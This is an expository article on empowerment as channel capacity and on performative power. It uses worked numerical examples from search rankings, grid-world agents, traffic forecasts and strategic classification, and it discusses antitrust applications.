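# Empowerment as channel capacity and the measured steering of populations by predictors

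## Background: channels, causal effects and predictions that change what they predict

Empowerment and performative power both measure influence. Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's choice of action could determine what it senses afterwards. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) surveys the early work on it. Performative power measures how much people would change if a firm deployed a different predictor, a system whose scores, forecasts or rankings people see or are subject to. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed it in *Performative Power* (2022) with antitrust cases against digital platforms in mind. Both definitions take a maximum over the available actions, so they describe what the actor could do, even if it never does it. Empowerment draws mainly on information theory and performative power on the statistics of cause and effect, so readers need a little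 background in each.

The main example is a search engine that can list either of two results, A and B, on top. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) gave 85 volunteers a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results and logged the position of each result they clicked. Google's first result drew 43% of clicks when the extension left it in place and 24% when the extension swapped it with the result below. In the example, A is Google's first result, and the two percentages are the chances that a searcher clicks it in each position. A real results page also has advertisements and further links, which the example groups together as "something other than A".

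### Channels, bits and capacity

| Order shown | Searcher clicks A | Searcher does not click A |
|---|---|---|
| A on top | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| B on top | 0.24 | 0.76 |

In information theory, a table like this is called a channel. It has one row for each input, here the order on the page, and each row gives the probability of every output. The table does not include how often the engine uses each order.

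Uncertainty about an output has a standard measure, entropy, which Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, put at the centre of the subject in 1948. For an output Y it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible values of Y. A toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has none. Shannon's reason for the logarithm was practical: adding one relay to a bank of relays doubles the number of states the bank can be in, and engineers would like to count that as one more unit. (He credited the word "bit" to J. W. Tukey.)

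Suppose the engine uses both orders equally often. Searchers then click A in 33.5% of searches, and the entropy of the click is 0.920 bits. Now suppose an observer also learns which order was on the screen. With B on top the uncertainty drops to 0.795 bits. With A on top it actually rises, to 0.986, because a 43% chance is closer to a coin toss than a 33.5% chance. The average of the two is 0.890. Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before and the average uncertainty after:

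I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 0.920 − 0.890 = 0.030 bits.

The quantity is symmetric, so it also measures how much one can learn about the order from the click. Three hundredths of a bit is very little. Someone who guessed the order after seeing only whether the searcher clicked A would be right 59.5% of the time, compared with 50% without that information.

The 0.030 depends on the equal split. An engine that lists A first in 99 searches out of 100 brings the mutual information down to about 0.001 bits, and one that always lists A first brings it to zero, since the click can reveal nothing about a choice that never varies. The table is the same in all three cases. To get a number that belongs to the table alone, one takes the largest mutual information that any pattern of use could produce:

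C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y).

This maximum is the channel capacity. For the search engine, it is 0.0295 bits, reached when A is on top 48.8% of the time. The equal split gives the same value to four decimal places. Capacity is also the highest rate at which a sender can transmit information reliably through the channel. Sending messages by reordering search results and watching for clicks on A would therefore take at least about 34 searches per bit.

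Shannon illustrated capacity with a teletype that has 32 symbols, so each symbol can carry five bits. At n symbols per second, its capacity is 5n bits per second. He noted that this is the maximum possible rate, whether or not the source feeding the machine reaches it, so even an idle teletype has its full capacity.

Capacity can stand for influence only if the table comes from intervening on the input rather than just watching it vary, as Salge and colleagues require. Suppose half of all searchers always click A and the other half never do. Suppose also that the engine has learned to tell them apart and lists A first only for those who want it. Its logs would show a click on A every time A was on top and never otherwise, which is one bit of mutual information. Yet swapping the order for everybody would change nobody's click. If the engine set the order by coin toss instead, both rows of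 the table would be 0.5 and 0.5, and the capacity would be zero.

### Two potential outcomes, one observation

Those logs mislead because they don't record what the same searcher would have done if the results had been in the other order. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets out a framework for defining this missing quantity and credits it chiefly to Donald Rubin. Each unit u, here a single search, has two potential outcomes. Y_A(u) is 1 if the searcher would click A with A on top and 0 otherwise, and Y_B(u) is 1 if the searcher would click A with B on top and 0 otherwise. Both are defined whichever order the engine shows. The causal effect of the swap on that search is Y_B(u) − Y_A(u).

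Nobody can observe that difference, because a search happens once, under one order, and the other potential outcome stays unseen. Holland calls this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Running the same search again the next day does not solve it, because the searcher may by then have read page A. Holland allows that in some settings people can reasonably assume what the unseen outcome would have been. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, and laboratory scientists make similar assumptions about well-studied equipment. Such assumptions are untestable, and they are much less plausible for people than for objects like lamps.

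The other way out is to give up on the single unit and ask about the average. The average treatment effect is the mean of the individual differences, and the mean of a difference equals the difference of the means:

E(Y_B − Y_A) = E(Y_B) − E(Y_A).

The right-hand side can be estimated without showing any search under both orders. One group of searches can supply the first term and another the second, provided the groups are alike in every respect except the order shown. Random assignment is the most dependable way to make them alike on average, so the browser extension assigned each new search at random. The result was 0.24 − 0.43 = −0.19. When A moved down one place, it lost 19 clicks in every 100, which is 44% of the clicks it had been getting (the paper's introduction gives 42%).

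An average effect of −0.19 does not determine how many searches changed. Moving A down may have removed the click on A in 19 of every 100 searches and added none. It may instead have removed the click in all 43 searches where A is clicked on top and added one in 24 others, changing 67 in 100. The click rates are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from the randomised data which occurred. Anyone who has used a search engine will find the first far more believable, but that relies on a judgement about how people behave.

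The calculation also depends on what statisticians call non-interference, the assumption that the outcome of one search does not depend on the order the engine showed in other searches. This seems safe enough for a small rearrangement that most people would never notice, which is partly why Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their changes modest. The assumption fails almost immediately on a road network.

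### Forecasts that move the traffic

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, though most of statistics assumes that it doesn't. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes drivers leaving a concert while an accident partly blocks the main road. A navigation service predicts that a small cross-country road will be faster, which is sound given the traffic at the time. But so many drivers believe the forecast and take the small road that it jams, which makes the forecast wrong.

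Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, named and formalized the way predictions in machine learning can change what they predict. Such a prediction can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two hospital models. A warning that a discharged patient is likely to return may prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. A forecast of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies.

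The central device in the formal treatment is the distribution map. For a predictor specified by settings θ, the map gives a probability distribution D(θ) over the data that the population produces once that predictor is in use. For a navigation service, D(θ) would be the distribution of routes and journey times under routing rule θ. The whole distribution matters because an average can omit most of the information in it. In a toy model in *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026), the most aggressive routing rule gives the shortest average journey but also makes journey times far less predictable.

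Deploying a predictor is an intervention, and Perdomo and colleagues point out that D(θ) is what causal analysis calls an interventional distribution, the one that results from setting θ by hand. The distribution map, written out with one row D(θ) for each available predictor, is a channel whose input is the choice of predictor. The table of click probabilities above is a distribution map with two entries. Hardt and colleagues describe D(θ) in terms of potential outcomes, as the distribution of the potential outcome under θ for a participant drawn at random. The map gives the proportions of outcomes under each predictor but doesn't match each participant's outcome under one predictor with their outcome under another, so it doesn't show which individuals changed. This is also why 19 and 67 in 100 were both possible earlier.

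In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents, all running on the same GPT language model, choose between two identical roads on each of 60 simulated days. A road used by n of N drivers takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute journey. When a daily message named the road that had been emptier the day before, the average travel time was 64 minutes. Adding one sentence, which warned that many drivers were expected to see the tip and switch, raised the average to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents crowded onto one road to avoid the expected rush to the other, which did not happen. With 47 drivers on the busy road and 3 on the other, any one of the 47 could have cut their journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone.

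Ezaki and colleagues, in contrast, tested twelve groups of 20 human players, giving six groups plain reports of the previous day's travel times and six the tip and the warning. Both sets of groups stayed near an even split. A distribution map therefore depends on the population as much as on the predictor, and nobody can infer a message's effect from its wording.

The same experiment tests two simplifications in the formal tools. One is that the distribution map, in its basic form, has no memory: the population responds to a predictor as though it were the first one ever deployed. Ezaki and colleagues replaced the tip and warning with plain travel times halfway through five runs. On the first day nearly all the agents rushed to the emptier road and jammed it, with travel times of 94 to 100 minutes. Some days later the average had settled at 67 to 74 minutes, close to the 70 to 74 of runs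 that had used plain travel times throughout. In this case a map without memory describes where the traffic ended up but not the jam on the first day.

The assumption of non-interference, that each agent's journey depends only on its own message, holds even less well. In groups of 20 agents, average travel time was 71 minutes when all of them received plain reports and 95 when all received the tip and warning. Under non-interference, a group with half its agents receiving each message would average 83 minutes, but it averaged 69. The agents who avoided the tipped road made room for those who took it, so the effect of warning one agent depended on how many others were also warned.

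A forecast can keep coming true and still change what people do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount an old dispute over whether a published forecast can be accurate. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast necessarily undermines itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that some forecast will still be correct after it is published, as long as the outcome varies continuously with the number announced. Suppose the share of drivers who take a side road is 0.8 minus 0.6 times the share the forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces 20%, 68% take it, and if the forecaster announces 50%, exactly 50% do. The second forecast is perfect, yet it puts 18 in every 100 drivers on a different road than the first would have. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability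 of Performative, Social Events*, extends the result with modern methods and shows that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions affect outcomes, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

So a predictor can reach low error in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average error of predictor θ on data drawn from D, and let φ be the baseline, the predictor now in place. Then

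Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term on the right is the error of the new predictor on people as they currently behave, and a firm lowers it by learning from data. The bracketed term is the change in error caused by the population's response, and a firm lowers it by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. An outsider cannot tell from a low total on the left which of the two the firm has done.

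Capacity measures how many outcomes an actor could select among, on a logarithmic scale. One bit corresponds to two outcomes selected at will, and the search engine's 0.0295 bits to about 1.02. How far people would move if the actor chose differently is a separate question that needs a different calculation. For the same engine and the same swap, at least 19 searches in every 100 would end differently.

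## Empowerment: how much an agent's actions could determine

In *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a score for an agent's situation that would not have to be redesigned for each task. An agent here is anything that acts and senses, such as an animal, a robot or a simulated creature. A modeller can score a bacterium's situation by the sugar around it and a person's by the money in their bank account, but neither score works for the other. They argued that more sugar and more money both leave more options open. Players of the board game Othello had similarly noticed that the number of moves open to a player is a good rough guide to how well that player is doing.

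Counting moves is not enough in general, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. Channel capacity deals with both problems. Let Aⁿ = (A_t, …, A_{t+n−1}) be a sequence of n actions starting at time t, and let S_{t+n} be the agent's sensor reading once the sequence is over. The agent's body and surroundings fix the probability of each reading after each sequence, which gives a channel with one row per sequence. The agent's n-step empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

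𝔈 = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; S_{t+n}).

Empowerment is zero when the agent's actions don't affect what it senses. It is one bit when the agent can reliably produce either of two sensor readings.

The 2005 proposal was partly a hypothesis about biology. Evolution corrects mistakes largely through death, which gives a small population little information to adapt from. In any species, an animal with a built-in preference for situations with more options would have some guidance before it made a fatal mistake. In 2013, Salge and colleagues still called the evidence for this idea inconclusive, and most of the work they surveyed used simulations.

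### Two steps on a grid

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper from the same year, placed an agent on a square grid. The agent can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. Over two steps it has 5 × 5 = 25 possible action sequences. In the open these lead to 13 different cells: the starting cell, the four next to it and the eight two steps away.

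Without noise the sequence settles the final cell, so H(S|A) is zero and the mutual information is simply H(S), the uncertainty about where the agent ends up. H(S) is largest when all 13 cells are equally likely, which gives

𝔈 = log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits.

Picking each of the 25 sequences equally often would not achieve this. Five of them return to the start and only one ends two cells due north, so the agent would end in some cells more often than others, and the mutual information would be 3.54 bits. The maximising distribution gives the double step north a probability of 1/13 and divides another 1/13 among the five sequences that return to the start.

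In a corner, where walls stop the agent on two sides, the same 25 sequences reach only 6 cells. Empowerment there is log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits.

Suppose that, one time in five, a gust of wind at the end of the second step drops the agent in one of the 13 cells at random. The agent in the open still reaches the cell it aimed for 81.5% of the time. H(S) can still be 3.70 bits, since every cell remains possible, but knowing the action sequence is no longer enough to know the final cell, so H(S|A) rises to 1.35 bits. The capacity is the difference, 2.35 bits, which is less than the agent had in the corner without wind. If the gust came every time, the agent could still end up in any of the 13 cells, but its empowerment would be zero. Noise lowers capacity because it makes the outcome depend less on the agent's actions.

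### What the maximising distribution is for

An agent does not have to follow the distribution that achieves the maximum, and usually doesn't. In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) separate the action an agent takes from the "probing" sequences, which exist only inside the calculation. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) call the maximising distribution "a device for scoring the state".

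The distinction matters most when researchers use empowerment as an intrinsic motivation, a drive that comes from the agent's own relation to its surroundings and needs no external reward. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, describe it as a way to judge which states are good to be in, rather than which actions are good to take. At each step the agent calculates the empowerment of every state it could move to and chooses the state with the highest value. In their experiments, simulated agents in a world of movable blocks rebuilt their surroundings under this rule, and agents with different bodies built recognisably different structures.

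In the grid, the actions considered in the calculation have little in common with the actions the agent takes. From the corner, the agent can reach 6 cells in two steps. From either neighbouring cell along the wall it could reach 8, so it moves to one of them. Its next moves take it to cells from which it can reach 11, then 12, then 13. After that, no cell within its reach scores higher, so the rule gives no further direction. At every stage the calculation spreads probability over many action sequences, but the agent simply moves away from the walls. If a fixed rule breaks the ties, its path is always the same, so its effective empowerment, the mutual information that its actual behaviour produces, is zero throughout.

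### Why capacity counts as causal

Mutual information is symmetric, so it doesn't indicate a direction of influence, and Klyubin and colleagues therefore call it "acausal". They argue that capacity is causal because it requires complete control over the input. Capacity is the maximum mutual information over every way of choosing the actions, with the rule that turns actions into sensor readings held fixed. Swapping the two roles would describe an agent that sets its sensor readings, with its actions following from them.

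The argument is sound only if the fixed rule describes what happens when someone sets the actions. A table built from the logs of the search engine that had learned its users' tastes does not meet this condition. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) made the condition explicit in *Keep Your Options Open*. In their version, the actions no longer depend on the agent's sensors but come from a random source unconnected with anything else in the system, so any correlation between that source and a later reading must come through the actions.

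### Choosing the sensor, the horizon and the starting state

Two people can apply the same formula to the same agent and get different numbers, because the formula leaves them several choices. The choice of sensor has the most visible effect. Here is the windless grid again, with two steps and four different sensors:

| What the sensor reports | In the open (bits) | In the corner (bits) |
|---|---|---|
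| Final column only | 2.32 | 1.58 |
| Final cell | 3.70 | 2.58 |
| Cell after each step | 4.64 | 3.46 |
| Both moves attempted | 4.64 | 4.64 |

The agent's abilities are the same in all four rows. Klyubin and colleagues intend this dependence, because they define what an agent does by what it can perceive. For example, a neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a certain neuron fire at will. If the patient never perceives any effect of the firing, directly or indirectly, that control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

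Klyubin and colleagues also calculated how a box in one cell changes empowerment. On the open grid, five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. A fixed box blocks some paths, which lowers the value nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. When the agent can push the box and sense its position, the value near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because each outcome now includes where the box ends up. When the agent can push the box but not sense it, the value is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as on the open grid, even though the agent moves the box just as much.

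The horizon n is the number of steps ahead that empowerment covers. With one step, an agent in the middle of a three-by-three room has the same empowerment as one in an open field, since both can reach 5 cells. With two steps, the agent can reach 9 cells in the room and 13 in the field. A longer horizon is not always better. In a maze of 100 cells, an agent with enough steps to get anywhere from anywhere scores log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits in every cell, so the score no longer distinguishes a good position from a dead end. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because every place is equally good to an agent with unlimited reach. A sensor that records too much has the same effect, as the last row of the table shows.

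The remaining choice is whether to calculate empowerment for one starting state or for a mixture. Suppose an agent's left and right controls are reversed in half of its starting states. In any one state the agent can still go either way, so its empowerment is one bit. If the calculation pools the states, each control moves the agent left half the time and right the other half, so the capacity is zero. Information about the starting state can therefore raise empowerment, and on average never lowers it.

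### Actions that respond to what happens

The 2005 definition uses open-loop sequences, in which the agent fixes all n actions at the start and carries them out without reacting to what it observes. This makes the calculation much simpler because each sequence can be treated as a single action. Salge and colleagues expected that letting the agent react would make little difference in most scenarios, but two of them later helped construct a scenario where it makes a large difference.

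In the "Windy Bridge" of Tiomkin and colleagues, a three-step bridge over water connects a cramped area on the left with a roomy one on the right. Wind sends the agent to a random neighbouring cell in 30% of moves, and an agent that lands in the water can do nothing more. Most action sequences fixed in advance risk ending in the water if they start on the bridge, so open-loop empowerment drops towards the middle, and an agent that always moves to higher values never crosses. This measure greatly understates the control an agent would have if it could correct its course after each gust. When Tiomkin and colleagues let the actions used to measure empowerment respond to sensor readings, the values rose steadily from left to right. Without wind, the two measures gave the same values.

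Feedback creates a problem of its own, though. Suppose an agent watches a coin toss and then raises its left or right hand to match, and the hand has no effect on anything it senses later. The mutual information between its actions and its readings is one bit, and its influence is nil. The information theorist James Massey had proposed a quantity in 1990 that separates the two directions. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give this directed information, for actions A and observations O, as

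I(A₁:ₙ → O₁:ₙ) = Σ I(A₁:ᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁:ᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the steps i from 1 to n, and the bar means "given what is already known from". Each term is the information that the actions so far provide about the newest observation, beyond what the earlier observations already provided. For the coin watcher every term is zero. The missing bit appears in the directed information from observations to actions, and the two directions always add up to the ordinary mutual information.

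Philippe Capdepuy used this quantity to define closed-loop empowerment as the largest directed information from actions to observations that any agent could produce. An agent here is a rule that may base each action on everything that has happened so far. Abel and colleagues extend the definition to arbitrary stretches of time. They also define plasticity, which measures how much an agent's actions respond to what it observes, and show that for any given agent and environment, the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. The environment can itself be another agent, such as an opponent in a card game.

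Values from the two definitions are not directly comparable, even without noise. Directed information includes the observation after each step, so the two-step value on the open grid is 4.64 bits, as in the third row of the table, instead of 3.70. Restricting the maximum to open-loop agents does not give back the 2005 definition on this grid, contrary to what Abel and colleagues state, because those agents already reach 4.64 bits. Getting 3.70 also requires discarding the observation after the first step.

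On the bridge, Tiomkin and colleagues maximise yet another quantity, the information that the actions and intermediate readings together give about the final reading. They chose it because a variant of the standard capacity algorithm can compute it, and they acknowledge that it includes effects of noise. For example, if a tossed coin stays on the table, the first reading predicts the last one perfectly, so this quantity is one bit even for an agent that cannot touch the coin. Some of the extra value on the bridge may therefore come from predictability rather than control.

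### Several agents at once

When agents share a world, each one's actions disturb the others' outcomes. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) treats this disturbance as interference, like that between radio transmitters. Because the agents' actions and states are continuous, each agent also needs a sensor matrix C, which picks out the part of its future state that counts, such as the angle of a pendulum, and a power budget P, which limits the total variance of its probing actions. Without the budget, an agent could make its actions so large that no noise would matter, and its capacity would have no upper limit.

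Shah and colleagues approximate the effect of small actions as linear. With one action and one sensed quantity, their formula reduces to

𝔈 = ½ log₂(1 + g²P / (σ² + v)),

where g is how strongly the action moves the sensed quantity, σ² is the variance of the sensor noise and v is the variance that the other agents add. An agent with g = 1, P = 3 and σ² = 1 has one bit of empowerment when it is alone. If the others add a variance of 2, it has half a bit. Each agent's best distribution depends on what the others do, so the calculation looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could raise its own value by changing its distribution alone.

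In one experiment, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums, and each agent could turn only its own hinge. When both agents maximised their own empowerment and one was much stronger, the strong one tended to swing upright, stay there and hold the other down. Agents of similar strength could both get upright, though each usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent. When the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left one stood up even when it was too weak to do so alone.

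The other experiment used a simulated flock of 125 agents that tend to align with their neighbours. When they followed only that tendency, they all ended up heading the same way, and their average empowerment over their own headings fell. When each agent maximised its empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In an earlier model by Charlesworth and Turner, agents that kept open as many different future views of their neighbours as possible formed a single aligned flock. Shah and colleagues mention the choice of sensor in connection with this difference, although the two models also differ in other ways.

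### Objections and replies

Empowerment does not depend on how different the outcomes are or whether anyone cares about them. The 13 cells of the grid give 3.70 bits whether they are a centimetre or a kilometre wide. If the cell two steps east held a furnace that killed any agent entering it, the two-step value would still be 3.70 bits, because the furnace would count as a destination like any other cell. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which maximising capacity means choosing 9 bits of control over irrelevant switches instead of 3.70 bits that would let a person reach any of four goals.

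Part of the defence is that danger lowers empowerment by removing options, once the horizon is long enough. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating all of a dead agent's actions as having the same effect, so that its empowerment is zero. This works, but the drop in empowerment before death can be small. With three steps, the furnace makes only the cell behind it unreachable, and empowerment falls from 4.64 to 4.58 bits.

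Their broader reply is that the measure is universal because it ignores meaning, since a designer would have to add any information about furnaces to the score. They recommend it for when all else is equal, and in their 2008 paper they add more specific tasks on top of it. Salge and colleagues concede that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek out a goal that leaves it with few options. This is a reasonable defence of empowerment as a default preference for an agent with nothing particular to do, but a much weaker defence of using it to measure how much somebody's influence matters.

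The dependence on sensor and horizon can be defended in a similar way, since a fish in a dark cave and an eagle should not value the same places. There is also some evidence that a short horizon can be enough. In a maze of 100 cells, Klyubin and colleagues found that cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all the others, so a ten-step calculation reflected something about the whole maze. But Salge and colleagues point out that a world can change completely just beyond the horizon, and that nobody has worked out in general when the local value is a good guide. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) offers a partial explanation by connecting empowerment with how sensitive a system is to small disturbances. A pendulum balanced upright is highly sensitive because a slight push decides which way it falls.

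Noise makes the distance between outcomes matter. If a sensor blurs neighbouring cells, the agent can reliably distinguish two action sequences that end at opposite edges, but not two that end side by side. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut that keeps only the few sequences contributing most to empowerment, and a little noise helps it by favouring sequences that end far apart. Once the outcomes are distinct, moving them ten times further apart adds almost nothing to the capacity.

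## Performative power: how far a predictor's choices could move people

Performative power, by contrast, is an average distance, for a reason that comes from competition law. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion over its shopping results. Google had changed its search algorithm so that rival price-comparison sites dropped in the ordinary results, often by several places, while its own comparison service appeared in an eye-catching box. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that the case centred on how much traffic a search engine can redirect by rearranging a page.

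The usual antitrust tools are a poor fit for that question. An authority normally starts by defining the market, by deciding which products compete with one another, and then looks at the firm's share of that market or at its prices. Hardt and colleagues cite two 2019 reports, one by the Stigler Committee on Digital Platforms and one for the European Commission, that describe how hard it is to define a platform's market. A video site, for example, competes with different firms for viewers, creators and advertisers.

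Measuring a platform's market power is also difficult. The Lerner index measures how far a firm can raise its price above the cost of producing one more unit, but viewers pay nothing, and nobody knows what a competitive platform would look like. Market share is easier to calculate, but it counts dormant accounts the same as active ones, and it is a poor measure of power if users can open an account elsewhere in a minute. Hardt and colleagues proposed measuring how much the firm's choices could change what people do, without reference to a market.

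### The definition

Let U be a population of people who deal with the firm and F the action set, usually a set of predictors the firm could deploy. Each person u has a data point z(u), which records the behaviour of interest under the baseline, and a potential outcome z_f(u) for every action f. Performative power is

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where |U| is the number of people, the sum runs over all of them, and E averages over any randomness in the outcomes. The supremum is the smallest number that no action exceeds. With a finite list of actions it is simply the maximum.

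Suppose, unrealistically, that an investigator knows how many hours of political video each of four viewers would watch per week under a platform's current ranking and under two alternative rankings.

| Viewer | Current ranking | Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Dev | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Ranking 1 would move Ana and Ben by three hours each and would not affect the others, for an average displacement of 1.5 hours. Ranking 2 would move Ana by one hour and Carla and Dev by two each, for an average of 1.25 hours. If these are the only alternatives, the platform's performative power is 1.5 hours a week.

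Under ranking 1, average viewing stays at 2.5 hours because Ana's extra hours cancel Ben's lost ones. The average treatment effect is therefore zero, while the average displacement is 1.5 hours. The formula measures how far each person moves before averaging, so movements in opposite directions add up. On a poster about the work, Hardt and colleagues summarize performative power as a "maximum average treatment effect", which is accurate only when everyone moves in the same direction.

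### Five choices

Calculating P requires choosing what z records and whose behaviour it describes. Hardt and colleagues give two examples for a platform like YouTube, which predicts how valuable each channel would be to each viewer and recommends channels accordingly. If the population is the viewers, z(u) could be the time viewer u spends on a certain genre, such as radical content, and the distance could be the difference in watch time. If the population is the creators, z(u) could record the length, type and description of creator u's videos, because creators adjust these to get a better prediction.

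The two versions can differ widely for the same update. A predictor that favours long videos might lead creators to pad all their videos while viewers keep watching about as much of each genre as before. The platform would then have a lot of power over creators' videos but little over viewers' habits.

The outcome can be in a different market from the action. In the shopping case, Google acted on its search page, and the outcome of interest was visits to price-comparison sites.

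Choosing a population also means deciding who to leave out. Among Carla and Dev alone, ranking 2 gives a performative power of two hours. In a population of eight that includes four people who never open the platform, the figure is 0.75 hours. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a general rule that if a group makes up a fraction α of a population, the firm's power over the whole population is at least α times its power over the group. A platform can have a lot of power over its own users but little over a market in which few people use it.

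Changing the distance can change which action counts as the most powerful. Suppose the distance is 1 whenever a viewer's hours change at all and 0 otherwise. Ranking 1 then scores 0.5 and ranking 2 scores 0.75, which reverses their order when distance is measured in hours. For creators, Hardt and colleagues suggest a distance based on production costs if the concern is the burden on creators, and one based on harm to viewers if the concern is the audience. Giving every video a new title would be a very small change by the first distance, but might be a large one by the second if the titles were misleading.

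Performative power depends on the baseline, which is easy to overlook because the 2022 formula includes it only through z(u). Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give it its own symbol, a₀. If the platform in the table were already using ranking 1, switching to ranking 2 would displace viewers by 2.25 hours on average, so its performative power would be 2.25 instead of 1.5, with the same viewers and rankings.

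Some questions require comparing a prediction with no prediction at all. In *Performative Power in Science*, the philosopher van Basshuysen uses "performative power" to mean the influence of a scientific forecast, model or other representation, which depends on how many people it reaches, whether they accept it and whether it matters to them. For a recession forecast, he compares the chance of a recession after publication with the chance if nobody had published one. A forecaster whom everyone follows might have great power by this measure but very little if the comparison is with a slightly different forecast. Van Basshuysen admits that it is hard to estimate what would have happened without the forecast. He suggests statistical methods such as synthetic controls, which combine similar cases to estimate the missing one.

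The last choice is the action set, and adding an action to it can raise performative power but never lower it. If the platform in the table could also use ranking 1 for Ana and Ben and ranking 2 for Carla and Dev, its performative power would rise from 1.5 hours to 2.5.

### What an investigator does not need to know

Once these choices are made, an investigator can estimate the effect of an action without knowing the platform's prices, its competitors or what it is trying to maximise. Hardt and colleagues add that the investigator also doesn't need to know how well the platform achieves its aims. These factors matter only through their effect on what people would do, and the potential outcomes already include that effect.

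"Performative Power" gives the example of a regulator who overlooks a competitor and so calculates too high a market share for the predictor. Performative power would still reflect the competitor's presence, because people who can go elsewhere respond differently when the predictor changes. It also reflects habits that are hard to model, such as using only one service or clicking whatever is on top.

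This is an advantage over methods that need a model of the market, but it doesn't entirely remove the problem of market boundaries. The investigator still has to decide whose behaviour to include, and a dispute about which shoppers belong to the population could closely resemble a dispute about the market's boundaries.

### A test on a simple market

To see whether the definition behaves as economists would expect, Hardt and colleagues applied it to strategic classification, a standard model of how people adapt to a predictor. A firm accepts or rejects each person on the basis of their features x. Acceptance is worth γ to the person, who can change their features from the original x_orig to x′ at a cost c(x_orig, x′). An outside option, such as a different service, is worth β. The person will therefore spend at most the surplus, Δγ = max(0, γ − β), on getting accepted. The model assumes that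 people choose the best features available to them:

x_f(u) = arg max over x′ of [Δγ f(x′) − c(x_orig(u), x′)],

where f(x′) is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. So people change their features only if the cost is no more than Δγ, and they never pay more than they have to. Changing their features doesn't change the underlying label, which is the fact about them that the firm is trying to predict.

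Suppose the natural lengths of creators' videos are spread evenly between 0 and 20 minutes. A platform promotes channels whose videos last at least 10 minutes. Promotion adds 3 to a creator's utility, each minute of change subtracts 1, and there is no outside option. Creators with a natural length between 7 and 10 minutes stretch their videos to 10. The rest change nothing, because those below 7 would lose more than they gain and those above 10 already qualify.

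Whatever predictor the firm uses, nobody ends up further from their original features than a cost of Δγ. This applies to their current features as well as to their features under any new predictor, so the cost of getting from one to the other is at most 2Δγ. (The argument requires the cost to behave like a distance, so that a detour is never cheaper than the direct route.) If L is the largest possible ratio of distance to cost, then

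P ≤ 2LΔγ.

If distance is measured in minutes, L is 1 and the bound is 6 minutes. A creator whose videos would naturally last 7 minutes could move the full 6. They currently make 10-minute videos, but would make 4-minute ones if a predictor promoted only that length.

A minimum length moves creators far less than the bound allows. If the platform raises the minimum to 13 minutes, creators whose natural length is between 10 and 13 minutes stretch to 13, those between 7 and 10 give up on the minimum and return to their natural length, and the other 70% don't change. The average displacement is 0.45 minutes, the most any minimum can produce.

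Personalisation raises the platform's performative power from 0.45 minutes to 3.2, because a platform that can set a separate rule for each creator can ask every one of them for the most distant length they would still agree to. In the example, the burden of adapting then exactly equals the value of the promotion to each creator. Hardt and colleagues prove that this is the most any firm could achieve in the model, assuming that the firm can use any rule and that each person has an identifying feature they can't change. A monopolist limited to one rule for everyone can fall far short of this maximum, although Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise the results in their survey by saying that a monopoly "maximizes performative power".

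Outside options reduce the platform's power. If another service offers creators something worth 2, the surplus drops from 3 to 1. The bound falls to 2 minutes, and the most a minimum-length rule can achieve falls from 0.45 minutes to 0.05. An outside option worth 3 or more leaves the platform with no power.

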